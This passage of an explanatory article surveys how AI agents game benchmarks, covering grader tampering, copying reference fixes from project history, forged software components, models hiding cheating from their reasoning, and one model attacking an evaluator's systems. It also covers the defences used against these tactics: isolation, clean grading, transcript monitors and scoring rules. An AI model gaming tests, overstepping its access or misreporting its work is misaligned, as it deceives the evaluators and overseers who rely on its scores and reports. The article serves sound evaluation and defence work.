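| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can influence | Scoring |
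| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that its task doesn't require | Both |

Isolation failures and excessive permissions can allow gaming of both the questions and the scoring, because the same access can let an agent read the answers or change its score. For example, unneeded internet access may let the agent find a published solution, and control over the whole machine may let it replace the program that runs the tests.

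BenchJack found 219 separate flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a few lines of code in each submission marked every test as passed without fixing the bug.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to exploit. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score. Wang and colleagues rated running the agent's text as code as the most serious problem in graders, and judge injection and weak string matching as among the mildest.

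Eight of the ten exploits worked mainly by fooling or altering the grader. The other two worked mainly by obtaining correct answers, which a more careful grader would also have accepted. The WebArena exploit read the stored answers to a web-browsing test, and the MLE-bench exploit reconstructed the hidden answers to a set of machine-learning competitions from the original public data.

In April 2026 the same Berkeley group published a related audit of eight benchmarks. Buntz reports scores of about 100 per cent on six, 98 per cent on GAIA (questions for general AI assistants) and 73 per cent on OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer). Hao Wang, the doctoral student who led the work, told him that many agent benchmarks are built without the design stages that ordinary software projects used to include. By May the group could exploit every task on OSWorld as well.

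### Repairs that hold and repairs that don't

BenchJack can also help fix a benchmark. A second coding agent receives the working exploit and the list of flaws, patches the benchmark, and hands it back for another attack. The table shows the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit before any repairs and after one round of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 100% | 100% |
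| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | Computer networks | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger software changes | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | Mixed agent tasks | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 100% | 6% |

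The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found a new one. Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table. After three rounds, fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks in each were exploitable, and none were in OSWorld or WebArena. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100 per cent, although only a third of AgentBench's tasks were exploitable at the start.

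The best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader read its results from somewhere the agent couldn't control. On FrontierSWE, the agent and the grader run in turn in the same environment, so each patch is another file that the agent can change or work around. MLE-bench, by contrast, failed because anyone could recover the hidden answers by matching the test data with the public originals, even if its maintainers moved the answers to another machine.

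*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar procedure that adds a third agent to confirm that honest solutions still pass. The paper calls a grader hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely following the instruction. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that the procedure reduced the success rate of attacks on KernelBench from 62 per cent to zero. A result of zero means only that one attacker found no further way to fool the grader.

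*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also repaired KernelBench tasks, but its attackers were stronger and did far better. They had notes on earlier attacks and defences. After the final stage of repairs, OpenAI's Sol could still exploit every task. Its individual attempts succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time, down from 98.7 per cent before that stage.

A repair that stops a known exploit may leave another route to the same information. Luo and colleagues describe a programming task whose maintainers had cut off access to a protected file in the project's history. The recorded exploit no longer worked, but the environment held a second copy of the protected material, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. The team found this only because they let agents try the repaired task again.

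### What an empty answer scores

Some faults take a skilled attacker to find, but others show up in the score when the evaluator submits empty, constant or random answers. On the medical exam, a blank paper should score zero, and either answering "A" throughout or choosing at random should score about 25. The careless program would pass all of these checks. Only a paper that lists every option would expose it, so the checks should include one.

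Zhu and colleagues found that on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. Some of the customers' requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the booking records unchanged, and an agent that does nothing leaves them unchanged too.

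The retail part of τ-bench has the same flaw on a smaller scale. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 tasks. The grader is otherwise quite strict. When the researchers corrupted one database entry that the agent had written in a successful run, the score correctly dropped to zero.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns the check into a formal requirement. If *f* is the metric, *a*₀ an agent that does nothing and *a*_ref a real agent used for reference, the metric is fit to be a headline figure only if

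*f*(*a*₀) + *ε* ≤ *f*(*a*_ref), with *ε* > 0.

The project adopted the rule after finding that an empty translation beat its real agent on every headline metric it had published until then. It was testing agents that translate database programs from one system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. One metric compared the behaviour of the original and translated programs, and treated two empty outputs as a perfect match. Eleven of the first 20 original programs produced no output, so an empty translation matched them perfectly.

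Random answers can also expose weaknesses in a grader. *CogArena*, a benchmark based on psychology experiments, has a script that presses random valid keys. *CogArena* (2026) reports that its developers tightened two checks, replaced one and dropped another because the script passed them too easily. The script still averages 31.31 points, partly because the benchmark gives credit for reaching the end of an experiment. This is acceptable if readers know the script's score, because they can then compare a model's score with 31 instead of zero.

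An evaluator can also build this comparison into the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales each result as

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

where the baseline is the score for uninformative answers. Applied to the airline tasks of τ-bench, this gives the GPT-4o agent (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −0.05.

The check catches only flaws that a passive or random system can trigger. An empty submission to SWE-bench Verified should fail because it leaves the bug in place, yet BenchJack's exploit passed all 500 tasks.

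### Exploitable and exploited

BenchJack's results show that an agent could earn points without solving the tasks, but not that the models on a leaderboard did so. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models might find some of the exploits hard to construct. Finding out what the models did requires reading the records of their runs.

Luo and colleagues at Scale AI had AI judges examine 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to test, and a violation only if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the marking scheme required an existing one. The grader missed this error, but the agent hadn't exploited anything, so the pass wasn't a violation. Two of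 the researchers also sorted 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31.

The table gives the share of passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro with at least one violation.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

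BenchJack could exploit every task on this benchmark, but the models' actual exploitation rates ranged from zero to 73 per cent. The share of tasks that can be exploited is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will exploit them. A benchmark's exploitability doesn't prove that a given score is false, and a low exploitation rate for one model doesn't mean the next model's will be low.

The declines in the last column are hard to interpret. A model that stops using a shortcut may fail the task, and failed tasks are left out of the calculation. This explains about 7 points of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The rest could reflect better behaviour, but the runs also differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the project's history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the change to better alignment.

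Other measurements vary just as widely:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the highest rate that Luo and colleagues report is 13 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, or 0.7 per cent, which is within the range of CAISI's lower bounds.
- METR found reward hacking by o3 in 30.4 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another. A possible reason is that agents could see the scoring program in the first set.
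- *BAITBENCH* planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks on purpose, and its judges found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of their decisions. Adding a rule about valid methods to the prompt lowered the rate by only 6 points.

The *BAITBENCH* figure measures how agents behave when a shortcut is readily available, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary benchmarks contain one.

The measured cases also differ in kind from most of BenchJack's exploits. On SWE-bench Pro, the models mostly engaged in item gaming, by finding the reference solution in the project's history and copying it. There is much less evidence that models often alter the grader during ordinary evaluations, although they sometimes do, as when o3 interfered with METR's timer.

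Gaming has affected published scores. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues cite a report that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score should have been about 61 per cent.

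## Why a defence against one kind leaves the other open

IQuest-Coder-V1 copied real fixes from the projects' histories, so a stricter grader would have accepted them too. Hiding those histories would have stopped the copying but not BenchJack's exploit, which marked every test as passed without fixing any bug.

Defences against item gaming limit what a system knows about the questions, while defences against scoring gaming limit what earns credit. On the medical exam, new questions stop a system that has memorised the old ones, but not one that lists all four letters. Better grading is needed to stop the second system, and it doesn't stop the first.

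Blocking one kind of gaming can also help less than expected, because the other kind may work on the same questions. Suppose a system has no medical knowledge, but it has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 questions and can fool the grader on 40. If the overlap is random, about 12 questions fall in both groups, so the system scores 30 + 40 − 12 = 58. New questions cut its score to 40, a drop of 18 points, although memorisation alone would have earned it 30.

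### Switching each defence on and off

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested the two defences separately and together on agents that do machine-learning work. Each agent gets a folder with data, a program that trains a model, and a program that measures the model's accuracy on test data. The agent must edit the code to raise that accuracy. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small pictures, and telling positive sentences from negative ones.

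The agent can edit the measuring program to report a better number, which is scoring gaming, or let the training program read the test data or its labels, which is item gaming. Atinafu and Cohen guard against scoring gaming by calculating the score with a clean copy of the measuring program that the agent can't edit. To guard against item gaming, they block access to the test data files during training.

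A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in every run. The researchers tested two language models under four protection regimes, with 120 runs for each combination, and the results were the same for both models.

| Protection | Runs with successful tampering | Runs with successful use of test data | Runs with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grader locked | 0% | 100% | 100% |
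| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment's design more or less guarantees these results, because the script makes the same two attempts every time and each defence directly blocks one of them. The experiment does confirm that the defences work as intended, and that neither also blocks the attempt the other is designed to stop.

The researchers also let the models work without a script and asked them to improve the metric. The models tried to change the grader in half of the runs but never tried to read the test data during training, so locking the grader would have been enough to protect the evaluation in these runs.

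That finding may not carry over to other agents. The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, both small and old by current standards. On SWE-bench Pro, much stronger models mostly copied the reference solution instead. The rate of exactly one half is also hard to interpret because it combines two types of agent, and it would be the same if one type always edited the measuring program and the other never did. Any edit to that program counted as an attempt, whether or not it was meant to deceive.

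The threat model also leaves out agents that break out of the operating system or tamper with the training data, and the logging can miss files that an agent reads through a separate process. Locking the grader made the unscripted runs about 25 to 31 per cent slower.

### SWE-bench Verified needed both repairs

The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source Python projects whose own programmers fixed them long ago, so the answers are public.

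Some agents could find those answers without leaving the test environment, because their copy of the project included its later history. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 search this history and read later changes, but never found Opus reading the fix for the bug it was working on. To prevent such lookups, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the bug report and allows no network access, as it describes in *SWE-bench Verified*.

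That repair doesn't change the tests, which can accept wrong fixes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write code that would pass the tests for 49 of the tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 per cent. In one case, the fake fix worked only for the exact file names in the test.

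Rajan counted a task as hackable if the passing code behaved differently from the real fix on any of the inputs tried. Some of those differences may be harmless. A more cautious figure for Sonnet 5.5 is 21.8 per cent, which includes only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report described. The attackers also saw the tests and part of the real fix, which an ordinary test-taker doesn't. The figures therefore measure how loose the tests are rather than how often models cheat.

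The benchmark has one scoring defence that works well. It restores the test files before grading. CAISI found that each of the five models it checked had edited test files on at least one task, and none gained from it. But restoring the test files can't help when the tests are too weak.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also reports the opposite fault, in which tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the bug report didn't specify.

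If all 82 problems were impossible for an honest solver, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84 per cent. Leading models had reached 80.9 per cent by then. The flawed problems have the same effect as the wrong letters in the medical exam's answer key. The highest honest score is probably somewhat above 84 per cent, since OpenAI describes the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a solver may sometimes guess what the tests require.

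A model that has seen the real fix doesn't need to guess what the tests require. One task's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software introduced a parameter with that name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark's tasks, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

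The two problems can make each other worse, even though they need separate repairs. On a task with an unfair test, a model that solves the task itself gets 0, while one that has memorised the fix gets 1. If someone repairs the test, both get 1, so the memorising model loses its advantage but keeps a point it didn't earn.

One task from astropy, a software library for astronomers, can be gamed in both ways. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote word for word a comment that the real fix had deleted. Rajan's attacker passed the same task with code that behaves differently when one of the benchmark's test functions calls it. Better tests would reject the attacker's code but still accept a fix written from memory. If the task used a new bug instead, a memorized fix would no longer help, but a trick similar to the attacker's might well still work.

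### The same two problems in its successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of those tasks are broken, some because they reject good work and others because they accept incomplete fixes.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired both the questions and the scoring in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. To protect the questions, they deleted the later code history and blocked network access while the agent works, except for its connection to the model. They did this after a leading model had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two thirds, but its original score had counted all 351.

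On the scoring side, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that automated audits had flagged. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The grader originally ran in the environment that the agent had just used, so an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version copies the agent's changes into a clean environment and grades them there.

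Closing the network may have encouraged some agents to game the scoring. Some agents that could no longer download a software component built a fake one outside the code they were submitting. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, also forged components. All of these runs passed in the agents' own environments and failed in the clean one. Though few, these cases show that an agent can try to fool the grader when it can't get outside help. Atinafu and Cohen's script couldn't have shown this, because it always made the same two attempts.

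Even with both repairs, neither problem has gone away completely. The fixes are still public and older than the tested models, so a model may have memorised them. And when Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, 23 still accepted a wrong fix. One reason may be that the engineers mostly repaired instructions and grading files. They didn't write new tests for tasks whose tests were too weak, and Dan and colleagues discarded 33 such tasks instead, so any weak test the audits missed is probably still there.

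### A benchmark built with both defences

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had the advantage of building their benchmark, *OWE-Bench*, from scratch. It has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster, and agents get 4 to 18 hours for each.

To protect the questions, the designers had experts write new tasks and hid the cases that decide the final score. Agents can search only a stored copy of the web from 1 October 2026, before the tasks were released. To protect the scoring, a separate offline machine collects only the files that the task asked for and grades them with clean checking code. Before accepting each task, the designers also told agents to try to exploit it for points, sometimes giving them the grader's source code.

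Fourteen models then made 2,912 attempts at the tasks. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit. They found exploit attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3 per cent:

- Inkling edited a program that collects the agent's changes, in order to hide some of them. The grader used its own copy, so this had no effect.
- GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random numbers used to create them, and failed.
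- Gemini 4 Argon added shortcuts for functions in the public examples of a programming task. All seven of those runs failed the hidden checks.
- In ten runs of a design task, models that should have written a general program for turning drawings into 3D parts submitted one that returned stored example parts. Six of these runs earned some reward.

No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. The runs that gained points mostly exploited a weakness in the task, and they gained little because the designers had set the zero point at the score of a plain copy. Cole and colleagues gave eight runs a score of zero, including two that had used memory outside the permitted area. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings.

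The hidden cases probably mattered more than the handling of those eight runs. Finished work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the cases agents could see. If the benchmark had used only the visible cases, Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth. Some of the 18-point gap exists because some hidden cases test different conditions by design, not because agents fitted their work to the visible cases. The gap is 12 points without the two tasks where the visible data came from another domain.

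The low rate of attempts is encouraging, but it covers only attempts that reviewers could recognise. They counted a run only when the agent's commands showed its purpose, and they left out eleven borderline cases. The benchmark is also very new, and its tasks and run records are now public, so later models could train on them, which the grader cannot prevent.

### Isolation

Some measures, such as isolating the agent from the answers and the grader, help with both kinds of gaming. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, the grader runs that code under a restricted user account. The account can't read the expected outputs, which protects the questions, and it can't write to the file that holds the reward, which protects the scoring.

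Blocking network access and putting the grader on another machine are separate restrictions, and an evaluator can easily set up one and forget the other. An agent without network access can still edit a grader on its own machine, and moving the grader to another machine doesn't stop the agent from downloading the answer.

Isolation can't remove what a model has memorised or make a weak test stricter. A clean environment also won't expose a forgery inside the submitted work, such as an imitation of a missing software library, so Dan and colleagues check submissions for forgeries separately.

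Too much isolation can make a test unrealistic. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, which a human engineer would also do. It now runs its coding evaluations offline but lets agents install software and visit approved sites in cybersecurity evaluations. An offline test may underestimate an agent that will have internet access when deployed.

The barrier also has to withstand a model that actively tries to get past it. AISI accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

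### Reading the transcripts

A reviewer who reads the full record of a run can spot both a search for the answer and an attempt to alter the grader. Reading thousands of long records takes too long, so evaluators use AI models to help. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing model a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples, and asking it to flag any other unintended solution. The reviewing models became more reliable when CAISI also gave them the intended solution.

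AISI used a similar monitor in its July 2026 study of cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs with at least one attempt:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The attempts included searching the web for solutions, probing the evaluation software for the answer, and attacking systems that weren't the target. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. It also reviews the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. So the rates don't measure the share of AISI's scores that are false.

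Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reviewing what it did. The models in the study didn't reliably admit to their attempts to cheat, and they called those attempts wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40 per cent of cases. A reviewer therefore has to check the actions, though these won't reveal memorised answers.

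### How many points a gamed run should get

When reviewers find a gamed run, someone has to decide how to score it. That decision is part of the scoring rule because it turns an output into points, though it can look like data cleaning. This choice alone moved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol from about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure to 71 hours when cheating runs were discarded, or more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

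The choice of rule can also change which model leads. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is behind it under the first rule and far ahead under the other two. Even the first comparison is uncertain, because the wide interval around Sol's 11.3-hour estimate includes 16 hours.

To see what each rule assumes in a simpler case, suppose a model does 100 runs, of which 50 are honest successes, 20 are honest failures and 30 are gamed.

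| Treatment of the gamed runs | Score | Assumption about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | The model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 50/70 = 71% | It would have done as well on them as on the rest |
| Count as successes | 80% | It could have solved all of them honestly |

Discarding runs with cheating inflates the score of a model that cheats mostly on hard tasks, because those tasks drop out of its average. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the 71-hour estimate is so uncertain.

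The evaluator can avoid these assumptions by closing the loophole and running the tasks again. If two thirds of the gamed runs then succeeded honestly, as with the copied solutions on SWE-bench Pro, the model in the example would score 70 per cent. Rerunning the tasks takes more time and money, and the agent may find another loophole.

Without a rerun, the best rule depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to use the agent for honest work should count gamed runs as failures, since those runs didn't deliver any. Someone who wants to know whether a model is dangerous should apply that rule more carefully, because a model that cheated on a task may also have been able to solve it honestly. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

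The rule also affects whether gaming pays. Suppose reviewers catch a share *d* of gamed runs, and every gamed run they miss earns a full point. If a caught run scores zero, gaming earns 1 − *d* points on average. With *d* = 0.8, that is 0.2 points, so a system gains by gaming any task that it has less than a 20 per cent chance of solving honestly. To make gaming worthless even on a task the system can't solve at all, the evaluator has to deduct

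*L* = (1 − *d*)/*d*

points for each caught run, which is a quarter of a point here. This is the penalty for guessing again, with the chance of escaping notice in place of the chance of being right. It can change behaviour only if the score feeds back into training or into a developer's choice of model. For a finished model that takes the test once, it changes only the number.

### Which defence covers what

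| Defence | Item gaming | Scoring gaming | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or held-out questions | Yes | No | Practice on similar questions; flaws that affect every question |
| Keeping test material out of training data | Yes | No | Looking up answers during the test |
| Deleting later code history and closing the network | Yes | No | Memorised answers |
| Giving every model the same practice | Partly | No | A poor choice of practice material; faulty graders |
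| Points deducted for wrong answers | No | Guessing only | Copied answers; weak checks |
| Stronger tests or a better judge | No | Yes | Correct answers that the system copied or remembered |
| Restoring test files and grading in a clean environment | No | Tampering only | Weak tests; forgeries inside the submission |
| Trying empty, constant and random answers | No | Finds simple flaws | Flaws that take skill to exploit |
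| Keeping both the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach | Yes | Yes | Memorised answers; weak tests |
| Reviewing transcripts | Yes | Yes | Memorised answers; anything the reviewers miss |
| Counting gamed runs as failures | If caught | If caught | Scores that understate what the model can do |

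## What secret questions achieve and how secrecy wears out

Keeping exam questions secret stops candidates from memorising the answers and also changes what they study. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Lazear (2006) asks when a school should announce what it will test, and compares the choice to policing speeding. If police can watch only a fifth of a road and hide, drivers have some reason to slow down everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers have a strong reason to slow down there and none elsewhere.

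Suppose a course has 100 items, the exam tests 20 of them, and a pupil gains 10 from each tested item they know. If the pupil can't tell which items the exam will cover, each item has a one in five chance of being tested, so studying it is worth 2 on average. If the school announces the 20 items, studying each of them is worth 10 and studying any of the other 80 is worth nothing. A pupil studies an item when doing so is worth more than the effort it takes.

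| Cost of learning one item | Items studied if the test is secret | Items studied if the school announces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works well for pupils who learn easily, but it makes the expected reward for learning each item so small that pupils who find learning hard give up, when they would have learned more from an announced test. In a class where learning takes some pupils 1 unit of effort and the rest 5, secrecy produces more total learning than an announced test if more than a fifth of the class is in the first group, although the others learn nothing. The school could get everyone to study everything by testing more than half of the items or by raising the reward above 25, but both are expensive. The best rule in Lazear's model therefore depends on how much monitoring costs as well as how hard learning is.

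In this model, a pupil who studies an announced item really learns it, but this often isn't true of AI systems. A developer who gets the exact questions in advance can have the system memorise the answers at almost no cost, which doesn't help patients. The argument for announcing therefore applies to topics, not exact questions. A small developer who can't afford to improve its system in every branch of medicine might still do useful work on heart disease if it knew the exam would cover it.

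### Publishing the rule and hiding the tasks

Truong and colleagues build a similar choice into a model of AI benchmarks in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator first publishes the rule for awarding points and the method for choosing tasks. The developer sees both and decides what kind of system to build. Then the evaluator draws the tasks and posts the score. Society cares about performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance, but the evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know others, for example from its own private tests.

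If the evaluator always uses the same public set, the developer's reward depends only on that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no such benchmark can guarantee the best result for society. They take a system that doesn't get the top score on the public set and imagine one further task at which it is so much better than its rivals that society would prefer it overall. The developer still has no reason to build it. The proof shows that every incomplete public set fails in some possible world, but not that any particular benchmark fails badly in the real world.

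Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret collection. The developer's expected score becomes an average over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Improving on any of those tasks raises the expected score, even if the evaluator has never thought of that task.

In the earlier example of ten equally important tasks, the exam covered four, and a developer could gain either 10 points on all ten or 15 points on just four. When the four tested tasks are public, concentrating on them is the better choice. When they are secret and the developer considers all ten equally likely to come up, concentrating adds only 6 points to its expected score, compared with 10 for training evenly, so it trains evenly. Concentrating becomes the better choice again once the developer expects more than two thirds of the test to come from its chosen four,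 because two thirds of 15 is 10.

Choosing test tasks at random doesn't by itself make a developer work on anything beyond the tasks the evaluator knows. If the developer knew the whole collection, a random draw from it would have the same expected score as a test of every task in it, and the developer would ignore everything outside. Drawing at random from a known collection saves the evaluator money, because a small test gives the same incentives as a full one. But whether secrecy broadens the developer's effort depends on what the developer believes about the secret part, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs can't always be measured. A developer who assumes that this year's test will resemble last year's may train narrowly even if the evaluator keeps the secret well.

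Hidden tests can also reward the wrong skills. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. They compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. Hiding the questions and the weight of each skill in them narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills gained weight in the hidden version. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand and treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it is weak evidence about real markets. Still, it is a reason to check that a hidden set measures the same mix of skills as the public one.

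### What each round reveals

Evaluators usually test more than once. Suppose that they draw *k* tasks in each round and that the developer learns afterwards which ones they were. After *t* rounds it has seen *m* = *kt* tasks, counting repeats. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and then adjusts them towards what it has seen on the test. The evaluator's blind spots gradually become the developer's too. The resulting loss to society is at most

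4*Bm*/(*m* + |*F*|),

where |*F*| is the number of tasks that exist and *B* is the largest difference between any two systems' scores on a single task. The fraction *m*/(*m* + |*F*|) is the weight that the developer gives to its observations instead of its original beliefs. With 1,000 tasks and 100 revealed, this weight is 1/11 and the limit on the loss is 400/1,100, or about 0.36*B*.

The loss can never exceed *B*, because no two systems differ by more than that on any task. The bound is therefore uninformative once *m* exceeds a third of |*F*| (here, 333 revealed tasks). A slightly more careful proof replaces the 4 with a 2, which halves the bound to 0.18*B* in the example and keeps it informative until *m* reaches |*F*|. The true loss may be much smaller than the bound.

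An evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks in each round, but this makes the scores noisier. If a system's scores on individual tasks have variance *σ*², its average over *k* tasks has a variance of about *σ*²/*k*. The table assumes 1,000 tasks and a *σ* of 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of one score | Tasks seen after ten rounds | Limit on the loss |
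|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 10 | 0.04*B* |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 100 | 0.36*B* |
| 30 | 5.5 points | 300 | 0.92*B* |
| 100 | 3 points | 1,000 | None |

Every one of these rows involves a tradeoff between secrecy and precision. Benchmarks that protect their tasks well have scores too noisy to separate similar systems, and those with precise scores expose most of their tasks within ten rounds. Testing every system on the same tasks helps somewhat, because an unusually hard set of tasks then lowers all the scores together.

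Truong and colleagues also simulated the game with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and an evaluator who knew only the questions that relied on four of eight underlying skills. The loss grew with every round, and faster when the evaluator revealed more questions at a time, in line with the theory.

Evaluators can also reveal questions by accident. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that used a restricted-access benchmark and avoided storing its questions. A search for question fragments before the data release still found 5,669 matches in 198 files, because the tested models had restated the questions while reasoning. Publishing full transcripts so that outsiders can look for cheating may therefore also reveal the test questions.

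### Learning the answers from scores alone

A developer can learn about hidden answers even if the evaluator releases only scores. Suppose an entrant in the medical exam may submit as many answer sheets as it likes and sees the exact total each time. It first answers "A" to every question, then changes the first answer to "B". If the total falls, the right answer was A, and if it rises, the right answer is B. If the total stays the same, one more try with "C" identifies the right answer. By repeating this for each question, the entrant can recover the entire answer key in at most 201 submissions without reading any of the questions.

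That method needs exact scores and an entrant who plans each step. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that works with random submissions. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden yes/no labels and the entrant submits 1,000 lists of coin flips. Nearly all of them score between 49 and 51 per cent. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50 and reverses every answer in those that scored below. The lists now agree with the hidden labels about 50.4 per cent of the time on average.

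The entrant then takes a majority vote on each label. On average, about 504 of the 1,000 lists have the right answer, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority is right for about 60 per cent of the labels. (In Blum and Hardt's published version, the entrant discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which gives about 57 per cent.) The advantage over chance grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of submissions to labels.

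All of this is item gaming, and a test with fresh items would eliminate it. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 labels, only 4,000 of which counted towards the reported scores. The combined list beat chance on those 4,000 but not on the rest.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each reported score is off by up to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, that is one percentage point. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to 0.00001. It protected itself better by limiting how often contestants could submit and by basing the final ranking on labels not used for the public scores. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends that any final evaluation use only examples on which contestants have never received a score.

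Real contestants seem to do much less damage than these attacks could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This may be because, as Blum and Hardt suggest, someone who checks the score only to see whether the latest attempt clearly beats the previous best learns very little about the hidden labels.

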